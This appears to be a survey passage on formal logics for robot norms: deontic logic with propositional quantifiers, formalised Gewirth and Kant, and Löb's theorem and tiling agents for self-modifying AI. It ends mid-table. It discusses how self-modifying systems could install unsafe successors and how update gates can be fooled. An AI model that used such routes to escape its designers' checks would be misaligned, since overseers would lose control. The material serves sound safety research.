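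Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, treat each norm as a separate objective and calculate the penalties for violations that will enforce a strict order of priority among the norms. They prove that a policy optimal for every norm at once also minimises the expected number of violations of each norm, with later violations counting for less. Such a policy exists only if the norms never conflict, so conflicting norms need priorities.

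Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, report that the calculation needed up to 256 GB of memory for two norms in a small environment. They also object to strict priorities, because a self-driving car whose first priority is to avoid collisions would never leave the garage. They instead search for penalties by trial and error, and accept slightly more violations of an important norm if this prevents many violations of a lesser one.

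They tested this on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player scores points by eating food pellets and, at certain times, ghosts. They trained neural networks with two standard algorithms, DQN and PPO. When norms conflicted, the duty to eat a ghost took priority. The table gives averages per game.

| Norms | Algorithm | Violations per game | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 3.71 ghosts eaten | 84% | 1,490 |
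| Eat no ghosts | DQN | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Eat no ghosts except blue ones | DQN | 0.053 | 90% | 1,214 |
| Eat a ghost before reaching 100 points, but eat no ghosts | PPO | 0.036 of the duty to eat, 1.03 of the ban | 82% | 909 |
| The same, and pause for a turn after eating a ghost | PPO | 0.033 of the duty to eat, 1.10 of the ban, 0.003 of the duty to pause | 90% | 1,030 |

In the last two rows, the agent ate about one ghost per game, the minimum needed to satisfy the duty to eat one. It almost always met the duty to pause, a contrary-to-duty obligation, while still eating few ghosts. The merchant did not achieve this combination under either full or weak compliance.

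The choice of algorithm mattered a great deal. With the two conflicting norms, DQN broke the duty to eat a ghost in 41% of games and won only 18%. All these agents received a list of facts about the game, such as where the ghosts were. Neufeld and colleagues also trained agents on images of the screen. Those agents learned the first three sets of norms, which contained no conflicts, but training failed on every set that combined the duty to eat a ghost with a ban. The researchers attribute these failures to the delay between failing to eat a ghost and receiving the penalty at 100 points.

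## Norms that quantify over norms, purposes and maxims

Some norms are about other norms. The robot's owner may require that it fulfil all its obligations, whatever they turn out to be, and that nothing be both obligatory and forbidden for it. Written directly as formulas, these norms contain *propositional quantifiers*, which range over propositions:

∀p (O p → p)

¬∃p (O p ∧ O ¬p)

If a proposition is the set of worlds where it is true, these quantifiers range over sets of worlds, so the formulas are second-order. *The Moral Law and The Good in Temporal Modal Deontic Logic* (Rönnedal, 2020) uses the first formula to define "the moral law is fulfilled" and proves the second in every system where each world has at least one acceptable world.

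He also gives some short arguments that seem to need such quantifiers. One starts from the premise that it is forbidden to torture a certain innocent child for fun, and concludes that something is forbidden. The next adds that nihilism is true only if everything is permitted, and concludes that nihilism is not true. With T for the torture and N for nihilism, the steps are:

O ¬T, so ∃p O ¬p

N → ∀p ¬O ¬p, so ¬N

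Both steps are valid, but the premise about the child is unnecessary, because any logic of this type forbids contradictions and so something is always forbidden. Rönnedal concedes that a nihilist could reply that only contingent obligations and prohibitions matter, meaning those whose content could be either true or false. Answering that nihilist does require the premise about the child.

### What ordinary deontic logic cannot express

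The norm against conflicts turns out to need no quantifier. Since a single conflict makes everything obligatory, including contradictions, the norm amounts to

¬O (Stop ∧ ¬Stop)

and any other contradiction would do as well.

To express the moral law that every obligation is fulfilled, an engineer needs a formula that is true in some worlds and false in others, and that can appear inside longer formulas such as "it ought to be the case that all obligations are fulfilled". Adopting O p → p as an axiom for every p would instead make it a law of logic that nobody ever breaks an obligation. Fritz (2022), in *Axiomatizability of Propositionally Quantified Modal Logics on Relational Frames*, makes a similar point about knowledge. A modal logic without quantifiers can have an axiom that everything known is true, but it cannot state that some truths are unknown.

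We can prove that no quantifier-free formula expresses the moral law by comparing two structures in which all worlds agree on every basic fact. One has a single world w, which is acceptable from itself. The other has an endless row of worlds w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on, and from each of them only the next is acceptable. Every quantifier-free formula has the same truth value at w as at every world in the row. Basic facts have this property, and "and", "or" and "not" preserve it. The operator O also preserves it, because the truth value of O φ at any of these worlds is that of φ at the one world acceptable from it.

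But the moral law is true at w and false at w₀. It is true at w because everything obligatory there is also true there. To see that it is false at w₀, let p be true everywhere except at w₀. Then p is obligatory at w₀, because it is true at w₁, but p is false at w₀.

### Collapse to a first-order condition

The quantifier in the moral law ranges over all sets of worlds, but the formula is equivalent to a very simple first-order condition. As before, let Acc(w, v) mean that v is acceptable from w. Then ∀p (O p → p) is true at w exactly when

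Acc(w, w)

Suppose w is acceptable from itself. If p is obligatory at w, then p is true in every world acceptable from w, including w. Suppose instead that w is not acceptable from itself, and let p be the set of worlds that are acceptable from w. Then p is obligatory at w, but w is not in the set, so p is false at w and the moral law fails.

The second half of the proof works only if the set of acceptable worlds is among the sets the quantifier ranges over. Fritz lets it range over every set of worlds, which is more than the proof needs. In Henkin's general models, comprehension guarantees this set because a formula defines it. Rönnedal's quantifiers range instead over the sentences of his quantifier-free language, so the equivalence can fail. All the worlds in the endless row satisfy the same sentences, so O p → p is true at w₀ for every sentence p, although w₀ is not acceptable from itself.

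Rönnedal recovers the equivalence with an extra condition. His language has a constant, "The Good is realised", which is true in exactly those worlds that are acceptable from themselves. If every acceptable world is acceptable from itself, then The Good is obligatory everywhere, so it is realised in any world where all its obligations are met.

A constant can also replace the quantifier altogether. In systems based on Anderson's proposal, O p abbreviates □(e → p), "necessarily, if e then p", where e is a constant without a definition. Logicians have read it as "the good thing", as "what morality requires" and even as "it is not the case that all hell breaks loose". Lokhorst (2006), in *Andersonian Deontic Logic, Propositional Quantification, and Mally*, adds propositional quantifiers and proves that, in most of these systems,

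e ↔ ∀p (O p → p)

The constant e means "all obligations are fulfilled". If e is true, then any obligatory p is true, because e implies it. Conversely, if all obligations are fulfilled, then e is true, because e necessarily implies itself and so is obligatory. An engineer who adds e to the vocabulary can therefore express the moral law in a propositional language.

### A principle that does not collapse

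Write P p for "p is permitted". McKinsey's principle, in its deontic reading, is

∀p (O P p → P O p)

Johan van Benthem and Robert Goldblatt proved independently in 1975 that no first-order condition is equivalent to the principle that if p ought to be permitted, then it is permitted that p be obligatory.

Van Benthem's proof uses a structure that one can picture as a set of legal codes. There are yes-or-no questions numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each question n has two worlds, yesₙ and noₙ, and from each of these only the world itself is acceptable. Each question also has a world openₙ, from which exactly yesₙ and noₙ are acceptable. For every complete list of answers f there is a world code_f, from which yesₙ is acceptable if f answers question n with "yes", and noₙ if it answers "no". From a starting world w, the only acceptable worlds are all the open worlds and all the codes.

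McKinsey's principle is true at w. Suppose that p ought to be permitted at w. Then p is permitted in each openₙ, so it is true in yesₙ or in noₙ. For every question, choose an answer where p is true. p is obligatory in the code with those answers. This code is acceptable from w, so it is permitted at w that p be obligatory.

By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, some countable part of this structure contains w and all the open, yes and no worlds, and satisfies the same first-order formulas. There are uncountably many lists of answers, so this part lacks code_f for some list f. Let p be true in exactly the yes and no worlds that match f.

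- Nowhere that is acceptable from w is p obligatory. Each open world also accepts the answer that f rejects, and each remaining code differs from f on some question.
- Everywhere that is acceptable from w, p is permitted. The only possible exception would be the code that disagrees with f on every question, and the countable part lacks that one too. In the full structure, every world acceptable from w has a partner, also acceptable from w, such that no world is acceptable from both. This is a first-order fact, so it is true in the countable part as well, and the only possible partner for the opposite of f is code_f.

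So McKinsey's principle is false at w in the countable part, although no first-order formula distinguishes the two structures. Propositional quantifiers therefore add expressive power to first-order logic over worlds. It is hard to think of an owner who would want this norm, though. The norm also becomes first-order if acceptability is transitive, because it then requires only that there is some acceptable world from which no other world is acceptable.

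### Which deontic systems stay decidable

A logic that allows propositional quantifiers everywhere may be much harder to reason in, even when a particular formula collapses. Around 1970, Bull, Kaplan and Fine studied modal logics whose quantifiers range over all sets of worlds. Fritz reports that they showed the strong logic S5 stays decidable, so an algorithm can determine whether any given formula is valid. Fine also showed that several weaker logics, including S4.2, no longer have a complete proof system. Kaminski and Tiomkin later proved that S4.2 and every logic weaker than it become as hard as full second-order logic.

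Standard deontic logic, which modal logicians call KD, is weaker than S4.2, so adding propositional quantifiers leaves it without any complete proof system. Deontic logicians often add two axioms. Under axiom 4, O p → O O p, whatever is obligatory ought to be obligatory. Under axiom 5, ¬O p → O ¬O p, whatever is not obligatory ought not to be obligatory. Adding only axiom 4 gives KD4, which is still weaker than S4.2 and so has the same problem. Ding proved that the quantified system with both axioms is decidable, and Fritz extended this to every system that includes axiom 5.

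| System | Condition on acceptable worlds | With propositional quantifiers |
|---|---|---|
| KD | every world has at least one | as hard as second-order logic |
| KD4 | also, whatever is acceptable from an acceptable world is acceptable | as hard as second-order logic |
| KD5 | every world has at least one, and they are all acceptable from one another | decidable |
| KD45 | all the conditions above | decidable |
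| S5 | all the conditions above, and every world is acceptable from itself | decidable |

In KD45, all the worlds acceptable from w have the same acceptable worlds as w. The relation Acc therefore only picks out one set of worlds, and a logic that quantifies over sets of worlds, with no relation between the worlds, has long been known to be decidable. S5 is decidable for the same reason, but it is useless for norms because it makes the moral law true in every world, so nobody can break an obligation.

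Axiom 5 is a substantial assumption about norms. If a stop command creates an obligation to stop, and the operator has given one in the actual world but not in some acceptable world, then the robot has fewer obligations in that acceptable world than in the actual one, and Acc no longer satisfies the condition for KD45. Decidability is also easily lost when a logic has more than one operator. Fritz notes that a logic with two unrelated S5 operators is again as hard as second-order logic. Logicians often use S5 for knowledge, so this already affects quantified claims about what two robots know.

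### Gewirth's principle and its purposes

Ethical theories often quantify over things that people would not normally call norms, such as an agent's purposes. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept, on pain of self-contradiction, that all such agents have a right to freedom and well-being. He called this the Principle of Generic Consistency. His argument, much shortened, is a chain of thoughts that any agent is supposed to be committed to:

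1. I act for some purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them, which means that others ought not to interfere.
6. Every agent can reason in this way, so every agent has this right.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, reconstructed the argument in Isabelle/HOL, using an extension of Carmo and Jones's dyadic deontic logic. They give purposes the same type as the meanings of sentences. Such a meaning is a function that takes a context, which settles who "I" is, and returns a set of worlds. The third step becomes an axiom that quantifies over these functions:

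∀P ∀a NeedsForPurpose(a, FWB, P)

Here FWB is the property of having freedom and well-being. The word "agent" also implicitly quantifies over purposes, since an agent is someone who acts on some purpose.

One could try to treat purposes as individuals and stay within first-order logic. Fritz, in *Propositional Quantifiers*, explains what this would take. The logic would need a name for each proposition, so that predicates can apply to it, and a truth predicate to turn the name back into a sentence. One of Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's axioms shows the difficulty. Slightly simplified, it is

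∀φ ∀a (◇φ → O (φ / □Good(a, φ)))

This means that if φ is possible, then φ is obligatory given that a necessarily regards it as good. φ appears once as a thing that is good and once as a sentence that ought to be true.

The proof itself seems to need much less. Wherever an axiom uses φ as a sentence, the proof substitutes "I have freedom and well-being". An engineer could therefore state each of these axioms for that sentence alone, treat all other purposes as individuals, and apparently still derive the conclusion. The higher-order quantifiers make the axioms general, which still matters for judging whether they are plausible.

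The formalisation exposed gaps in Gewirth's argument, which Fuenmayor and Benzmüller filled with new premises:

- The axiom above, which leads from what an agent necessarily values to what ought to be the case. Gewirth's argument does not state it.
- An amended version of Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can". The proof needs "ought implies *ought to* can": if something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible.
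- An axiom that somebody interferes with a state of affairs exactly when that state is not possible.

With these additions, Isabelle checks the whole proof in under a second, and a model finder confirms that the axioms are consistent. But some of the added axioms are questionable. The last one implies that if an avalanche makes it impossible for someone to be well, then somebody is interfering. The argument depends most on the first, and a critic of Gewirth is likely to deny that valuing something, even necessarily, creates an obligation.

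This matters for András Kornai's 2014 proposal to use Gewirth's principle to keep artificial general intelligence safe. A machine that recognises itself and humans as purposive agents would have to respect everyone's freedom and well-being or contradict itself. Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori develop the idea in *Safety without alignment* (2023). They argue that a machine's alignment with human values may fade as it evolves, whereas its rationality can only increase, because more rational machines will outcompete the others. They conclude that basing the machine's ethics on its reasoning would be safer.

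They admit that much of this is still a research plan. They do not know how to make a system's deductive part govern the rest of it, and they propose to experiment in a sandbox where theorem provers are the only tools a system can use. The formalisation also suggests that a machine can reject Gewirth's conclusion without contradicting itself if it rejects the premise about value and obligation. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller treat their axioms as explanations of what words like "good" and "interfere" mean, so Kornai's argument works only if a rational machine must share those concepts.

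### Kant's universal law

Under Kant's Formula of Universal Law, people should act only on maxims that they can at the same time will to become universal laws. A *maxim* is the principle on which someone acts, including the purpose. Suppose the delivery robot acts on the maxim "when my parcel is late, I will hold the lift so that the parcel arrives on time". If every robot did this, the lifts would all be standing still, and holding one would no longer get a parcel delivered on time. On the "practical contradiction" reading of Kant, which the philosopher Christine Korsgaard defends, the maxim is forbidden because it defeats its own purpose once everyone adopts it.

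Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, adds the law to Carmo and Jones's logic as a single axiom. A maxim M is a triple (C, A, G) of circumstances, act and goal. An agent *wills* it if, whenever C is true, the agent does A. The maxim is *effective* for an agent if G comes about exactly when that agent wills it, and it is *not universalisable* if it is not effective when everyone wills it. The law is then

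∀M ∀s ((WellFormed(M, s) ∧ ¬Universalisable(M, s)) → Prohibited(M, s))

C and G are sets of worlds, and A is a function from people to sets of worlds, so "for every maxim" is a second-order quantifier if worlds and people are the individuals.

The condition that M be well-formed excludes maxims whose circumstances already include the act or the goal, such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast". Singh found that the law is inconsistent without this condition, presumably in part because nobody could obey a ban on an act in circumstances that already include it. Kant scholars had not discussed the condition, and Singh discovered the need for it by writing the law formally.

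Singh's system can distinguish lies from jokes. Both involve saying something false, but only a lie needs somebody to believe it to achieve its goal. Given the assumption that nobody believes a statement if everyone lies about it, Isabelle proves that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible. With a few more assumptions, it also proves that one may lie to a murderer who is hiding his intentions in order to find a victim.

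Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, avoids quantifying over maxims. The variables in this logic stand only for objects, agents and actions, and a maxim is a formula For(φ₁, φ₂), "I will do φ₁ for the purpose φ₂". For robot r and lift 3, the maxim is

For(Does(r, hold(lift₃)), OnTime(r))

A procedure then rewrites the formula as a universal law. It replaces the agent and everything else named in the purpose with variables bound by "for all", and replaces whatever is named only in the act with variables bound by "there is":

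∀a (Wills(a, OnTime(a)) → ∃l Does(a, hold(l)))

In words, the law is that every agent who wants to be on time holds some lift. The maxim is permissible if the facts about the world, together with the agent's willing both the maxim and this law, do not imply a contradiction. Here they do, because holding a lift works only if others do not do the same. To will the maxim, the robot must regard holding the lift as a way to be on time, but to will the law is to will a world where holding the lift does not work.

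The rewriting has an advantage over Singh's version, in which, as Singh acknowledges, people can tailor a maxim's circumstances to themselves. A robot with the serial number 7 could adopt the maxim "when the robot with a late parcel is number 7, it will hold the lift". Only that robot would ever act on the maxim, so it would remain effective even if every robot willed it. Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims for this reason, and the rewriting replaces the names of particular agents. But the result still depends on how the act is described. In Olson's example, a murderer who describes the act as destroying a collection of cells might get permission.

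The price is that Kant's law is no longer a sentence of the logic. It is a rule that people or programs apply from outside to one maxim at a time. Olson's logic can state that a particular maxim is permissible, and its variables can range over the actions in a maxim, but a purpose is a formula, and no variable can stand for a formula. There is therefore no single sentence for "every maxim that cannot be universalised is impermissible", or for the instruction that an owner would most like to give the robot:

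∀M (ActsOn(r, M) → Permissible(M))

An agent that uses Olson's logic can obey this instruction but cannot derive anything from it, deny it or ask whether another agent obeys it. The rule also makes permissions hard to establish. A maxim is permissible when no contradiction follows, and because the logic contains first-order logic, no algorithm can confirm this in every case. A prover that has found no contradiction after an hour might still find one if it runs longer.

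### Higher-order logic as a workbench

Singh's system and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's system both use *semantic embedding*, which means defining the operators of one logic inside another. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) turns this technique into a general method called LogiKEy, which has three layers. The user defines a deontic logic in higher-order logic, writes an ethical or legal theory in that deontic logic, and then tests the theory on examples. If an example gives an absurd result, the user can change the theory or the deontic logic without writing a new theorem prover.

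To embed standard deontic logic, one treats each proposition as a function from worlds to truth values. The notation λx means "the function that takes x and returns what follows". The obligation operator is then

O := λφ. λw. ∀v (Acc(w, v) → φ(v))

This is the first-order definition of O, rewritten as a function of a proposition φ and a world w. The norm O(Stop → ¬Motor), evaluated at w, unfolds into

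∀v (Acc(w, v) → (Stop(v) → ¬Motor(v)))

The user can go on writing O, because the prover unfolds the definition in the background. To obtain standard deontic logic, one adds the axiom that every world has an acceptable world. A quantifier over propositions needs no special treatment, since higher-order logic already has variables for functions. The moral law at w becomes

∀p (∀v (Acc(w, v) → p(v)) → p(w))

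and a prover can show that this is equivalent to Acc(w, w) by choosing λv. Acc(w, v) for p.

Some AI researchers are sceptical of the method because higher-order logic is undecidable. Benzmüller and colleagues answer that a decidable problem remains decidable after the translation. The unfolded stop norm is an ordinary first-order formula, and the higher-order provers pass such formulas to specialised programs that handle them efficiently.

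The same example shows why an embedding is no evidence that a norm needs higher-order logic. The definition of O is higher-order because O takes a function as its argument, but once the prover unfolds that definition, nothing higher-order is left in the stop norm. A norm needs higher-order logic only if a quantifier over sets or functions remains after the unfolding and no equivalent formula can do without it. In Singh's axiom, the quantifier over maxims remains. A verdict on one maxim, such as the ban on lying, uses only the instance of the axiom for that maxim, so an engineer who wants only such verdicts could write down the instances one by one. But a robot that has to reason about maxims nobody has listed yet needs the quantifier.

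## Agents that must trust their own proofs

Suppose the delivery robot may rewrite its own software, on condition that it first proves the new version safe. Write Safe(v) for "version v, and every version installed after it, keeps the motor off while the stop command is in force". Since numbers can code programs, proofs and finite sequences of inputs,

∀v (Installs(v₀, v) → Safe(v))

is a first-order sentence of arithmetic, where v₀ is the version the robot runs now.

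The designers know that v₀ installs v only after finding a proof of Safe(v). To conclude that v is safe, they also need the premise that everything the robot's proof system proves is true. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that an agent that delegates must affirm in advance every judgement its successor might make, rather than approve a single action.

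### Stating that every theorem is true

Let the robot's proof system T be Peano arithmetic, the standard first-order axioms for the natural numbers. In this section □φ means "T proves φ", which is itself a sentence of arithmetic. A *reflection principle* expresses, at least partly, that T's theorems are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) gives as an example the infinite set of sentences

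□φ → φ

with one sentence for each φ. First-order arithmetic cannot replace this list with "for every φ, □φ → φ", because a variable can stand for the number that codes φ but not for φ itself. Like a first-order version of Gewirth's principle, a single sentence would need a truth predicate:

∀x (Provable(x) → True(x))

Logicians call this the *global reflection principle*. It is strictly stronger than all the sentences on the list together. Tarski proved that arithmetic cannot define True for all its own sentences. If it could, some sentence λ would be equivalent to "λ is not true", which is a contradiction.

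One workaround is to add True as a new symbol, with axioms such as "a conjunction is true exactly when both its parts are". According to *The two halves of disjunctive correctness* (2021), these axioms alone prove nothing new about numbers. If induction also applies to formulas that contain True, global reflection follows by induction on the length of proofs.

Second-order logic can define the predicate instead:

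True(x) := ∀X (Tarski(X) → X(x))

Here Tarski(X) means that X contains every correct equation and no incorrect ones, contains a conjunction exactly when it contains both parts, and so on for the other connectives and quantifiers. Only one set of arithmetical sentences meets these conditions. The two methods are closely related, and *The Mostowski Bridge* (2025) connects theories with a truth predicate to extensions of a weak second-order arithmetic.

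The robot may not need either method. For a single safety property,

∀v (□Safe(v) → Safe(v))

is one first-order sentence, because only the number v varies. This is an instance of *uniform reflection*. The robot needs a truth predicate or second-order logic only if it must trust its successor's theorems on every subject. Even a broad range of subjects may be manageable, since arithmetic can define truth for sentences whose quantifiers have limited complexity.

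If T is consistent and proves Safe(v), then version v is safe. If v were unsafe, some finite sequence of inputs would lead to a violation, and T could prove this by working through the steps. Since T also proves Safe(v), it would be inconsistent. So the robot's designers need only assume that T is consistent, which is easy to state in first-order arithmetic but which T cannot prove.

### Löb's theorem

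Löb's theorem states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. In other words, T can prove that a proof of φ would be trustworthy only when it can already prove φ. The derivation uses three facts about provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions:

- If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- T proves □φ → □□φ.

It also uses a self-referential sentence ψ, which T proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ.

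1. T proves ψ → (□ψ → φ), which is half of the equivalence.
2. By the first two conditions, T proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
3. T also proves □ψ → □□ψ, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
4. By the supposition, T therefore proves □ψ → φ.
5. This is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ, and hence □ψ.
6. From □ψ and □ψ → φ, T proves φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", then □φ → φ is equivalent to "T is consistent". A system like T that proves its own consistency therefore proves that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

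### The obstacle for self-modifying agents

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) study agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn, like tiles repeating across a floor. They found that Löb's theorem obstructs the most straightforward design, and called this problem the *Löbian obstacle*.

Suppose v₀ installs a version v only if T proves Safe(v), and the designers have verified everything else about v₀. The natural way to prove Safe(v₀) in T is to prove ∀v (□Safe(v) → Safe(v)) first. T would then prove □Safe(v) → Safe(v) for each particular version, so by Löb's theorem it would prove that each version is safe, including one that keeps the motor running whatever the operator does. T can also prove that this version is unsafe, so T would be inconsistent.

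If the designers reason in a stronger system, T plus uniform reflection for T, they can prove that v₀ is safe. But v₀ still reasons in T, so it cannot approve a successor that accepts every proof in T. It can approve one that accepts only proofs in a weaker system that T can prove reliable. That successor must in turn limit its own successor to a still weaker system, so each generation can prove less than the one before.

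In the forum exchange *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, one participant proposes requiring a safety proof for every modification. This would exclude some safe modifications that have no proof, but he considers that a small loss. Another participant replies that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers developed the work on tiling, started from this strategy, and that the difficulty is showing that a successor that follows it will be safe, not the loss of the excluded modifications.

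Logics of knowledge and belief have the same problem if they allow self-referential sentences. In S5, whatever an agent knows is true, so □φ → φ is an axiom for every φ, and every φ is then provable by Löb's theorem. KD45, a common logic of belief, replaces this axiom with the weaker assumption that nobody believes a contradiction, but a contradiction still follows by Löb's theorem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* presents two replacements. Any logic that allows self-referential sentences and avoids this problem must weaken at least one of the three conditions that Löb's theorem requires.

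### Restricting what may change

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) describes a simpler remedy. A system accepts an update if the update comes with a proof that the new version is safe until the next replacement, and if it either leaves the replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, unchanged or removes it altogether. The designers then need to establish just once that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that the conclusions of valid proofs are true. The system can never improve its own replacement mechanism, but this seems a minor drawback for a delivery robot.

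The theorem prover Milawa lets users replace its entire proof checker, for example with a faster one. They must first prove that every sentence provable with the new checker is also provable with the old one.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next, and no agent's deductive power falls below a fixed level. They describe this as only a partial answer to the puzzles about rational coherence.

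### Reflection in higher-order logic

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a reflection principle in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL). They distinguish *outer* HOL, in which they prove theorems, from *inner* HOL, a copy of the logic whose formulas and proofs are objects in outer HOL. An earlier theorem states that anything provable in inner HOL is true in every model of inner HOL. Given a formula, their program builds one such model and proves that the formula means the same there as in outer HOL. The formula is therefore true in outer HOL if it is provable in inner HOL.

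The model has to contain copies of the ordinary types of outer HOL, so they assume a very large type, whose size is a *strongly inaccessible cardinal*. This is an uncountable size that cannot be reached by taking all the subsets of a smaller set, or by combining smaller sets when there are fewer than that many of them. The usual axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, cannot prove that such a size exists. The assumption is stronger than necessary, but set theorists have studied it thoroughly. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that it replaces the more complicated assumption, made in Kumar's earlier work, that HOL contains a model of set theory.

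The program proves reflection separately for each formula a user submits, although a formula with a number variable covers infinitely many cases at once. Higher-order logic can define truth for arithmetic but, by Tarski's argument, cannot define truth for all of its own sentences.

This principle works only once, because the proofs in inner HOL cannot themselves assume a strongly inaccessible cardinal. To make it repeatable, Fallenstein and Kumar assume chains of such cardinals, each larger than the last. Let LCA(t) mean that there is a chain of t of them, and let Safe(t, v) mean that version v and its successors behave safely for t updates. They prove that

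if inner HOL proves ∀t (LCA(t) → Safe(t, v)), then ∀t (LCA(t+1) → Safe(t, v)).

Suppose the robot installs v only if it has a proof of ∀t (LCA(t) → Safe(t, v)). Given LCA(t+1), every version it installs is then safe for t updates, so the robot itself is safe for t+1. The designers check Safe(0, v₀) separately, and together these results give

∀t (LCA(t) → Safe(t, v₀))

This has the same form as the statement that v₀ requires of its successors. Each generation can therefore use the same rule as its parent, because the extra cardinal that reflection requires matches the update the robot has just used up. Fallenstein and Kumar call this technique *model polymorphism*.

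The designers still have to believe LCA(t) for every t. That would follow from the existence of a *Mahlo cardinal*, a much stronger assumption, though not an unusual one in set theory. Gödel's theorem makes some extra assumption unavoidable, and this one is so strong because HOL is so strong. A robot that needs only arithmetic could use much weaker assumptions, like those in the sequences of theories Turing and Feferman studied, which start from Peano arithmetic and repeatedly add reflection principles. Fallenstein and Kumar left building a self-modifying system to future work.

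### Trust without a proof

Other researchers no longer require proof. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a bounded period. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport consider agents that maximise expected utility, because Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their agents use *updateless decision theory*, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation.

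If the agent chooses its whole policy at once, it is easy to prove that it never strictly prefers to modify itself. Any self-modifying policy has a counterpart that behaves the same way without self-modification, and Demski and colleagues assume that only outward behaviour affects utility. But this agent makes all its decisions at the start, so it never has to trust a decision it will make later.

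Their more interesting theorem is about an agent that chooses one action at a time and knows only that its later choices will follow the same rule. The theorem relies on the strong assumptions that each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation, and that the agent estimates the value of its best future choice at least as highly as if it knew what that choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. A working note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows errors in this estimate and shows that they carry over to the result without growing. The errors must still shrink to zero as the agent learns for it to lose all incentive to modify itself, and even then the agent is only as safe as its decision rule.

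Instead of having the robot judge its successors, one could use a separate automatic gate to accept or reject updates. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept all improvements and nothing else. Given any such gate, one can write a program that runs the gate on the program's own code, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. Letting the gate make random choices does not help if it must be right at least two thirds of the time on every update.

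This does not rule out a gate that requires proofs, because such a gate may reject some improvements. Moser and colleagues also show that a gate can judge a score without error if the score is based on a limited number of computing steps, because the gate can run each candidate for that long. But they construct a chain of updates in which this score rises with every update while true performance falls.

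### Time steps that do not exist

This literature contains another argument for second-order logic. First-order arithmetic has models with *non-standard* numbers, which come after all the ordinary ones. If t ranges over time steps, "for every t, the motor is off" then also covers steps that no clock will ever reach. Yudkowsky, in *Second-Order Logic*, grants that first-order arithmetic rules out many models and can prove, for example, that there are infinitely many primes. But it still allows more than one model, while the second-order induction axiom narrows them down to one, so Yudkowsky concludes that second-order logic can pin down the numbers people mean.

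The extra numbers matter more for a robot's proofs of "eventually" claims than for its proofs of "never" claims. A consistent system that includes basic arithmetic can prove a false claim that a program eventually does something, but, as the argument about Safe showed, it cannot prove a false claim that a program never does something. By Gödel's theorem, if T is consistent, so is T plus the axiom "T is inconsistent". Suppose a robot searches through all proofs in T, one per step, and parks when it finds a contradiction. The extended system proves that the robot eventually parks, although it will roll forever. In the models of that system, the robot parks at a non-standard step.

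The same models show why T cannot prove that a successor relying on T is safe. At a non-standard step in these models, the successor finds a "proof" that an unsafe version is safe, and installs that version.

Steven Landsburg replies in *Accounting for Numbers* that Yudkowsky explains numbers only by assuming an account of sets. One must already understand what second-order axioms mean to work out what follows from them, so their meaning cannot come from the rules of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise notes that standard semantics takes certain mathematical concepts for granted.

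Landsburg's objection seems right about machines. A robot can apply only rules that a computer can follow, and those rules are equally valid under Henkin semantics, where "every set" may leave out the set of ordinary numbers. Second-order axioms do let the robot prove more, including that Peano arithmetic is consistent and therefore that the robot searching for a contradiction in T never parks. But if the robot searches for a contradiction in the second-order axioms instead, those axioms cannot prove that it never parks, unless they are inconsistent.

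## What each logic costs to check

Checking a requirement can mean any of three tasks. *Satisfiability checking* means finding out whether any system could meet the requirement, which engineers want to know before they try to build a robot whose requirements may contradict each other. *Model checking* means finding out whether a given finite system meets it. *Theorem proving* means proving that every system that satisfies certain assumptions meets it, such as every robot with a given braking rule, in a building of any size.

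A requirement follows from some assumptions exactly when no system satisfies the assumptions and violates the requirement. An algorithm that decides satisfiability would therefore also decide which formulas are theorems. Model checking, however, is decidable for some logics in which satisfiability is not.

### Runs and sets of runs

The table compares the temporal logics, based on the March 2026 version of the paper in which Frenkel and colleagues settled the complexity of Hyper²LTL. It lists satisfiability by any set of runs separately from satisfiability by a finite system, because some formulas are true of a set of runs that no finite system can produce. The last row covers the fragment in which rules for adding runs define each quantified set, which is enough to express common knowledge.

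| Logic | Does any set of runs satisfy it? | Does any finite system satisfy it? | Does this finite system satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| HyperLTL | Σ¹₁-complete | Σ⁰₁-complete | Tower-complete |
| HyperQPTL | Σ²₁-complete | Σ⁰₁-complete | Tower-complete |
| Hyper²LTL | third-order arithmetic | third-order arithmetic | third-order arithmetic |
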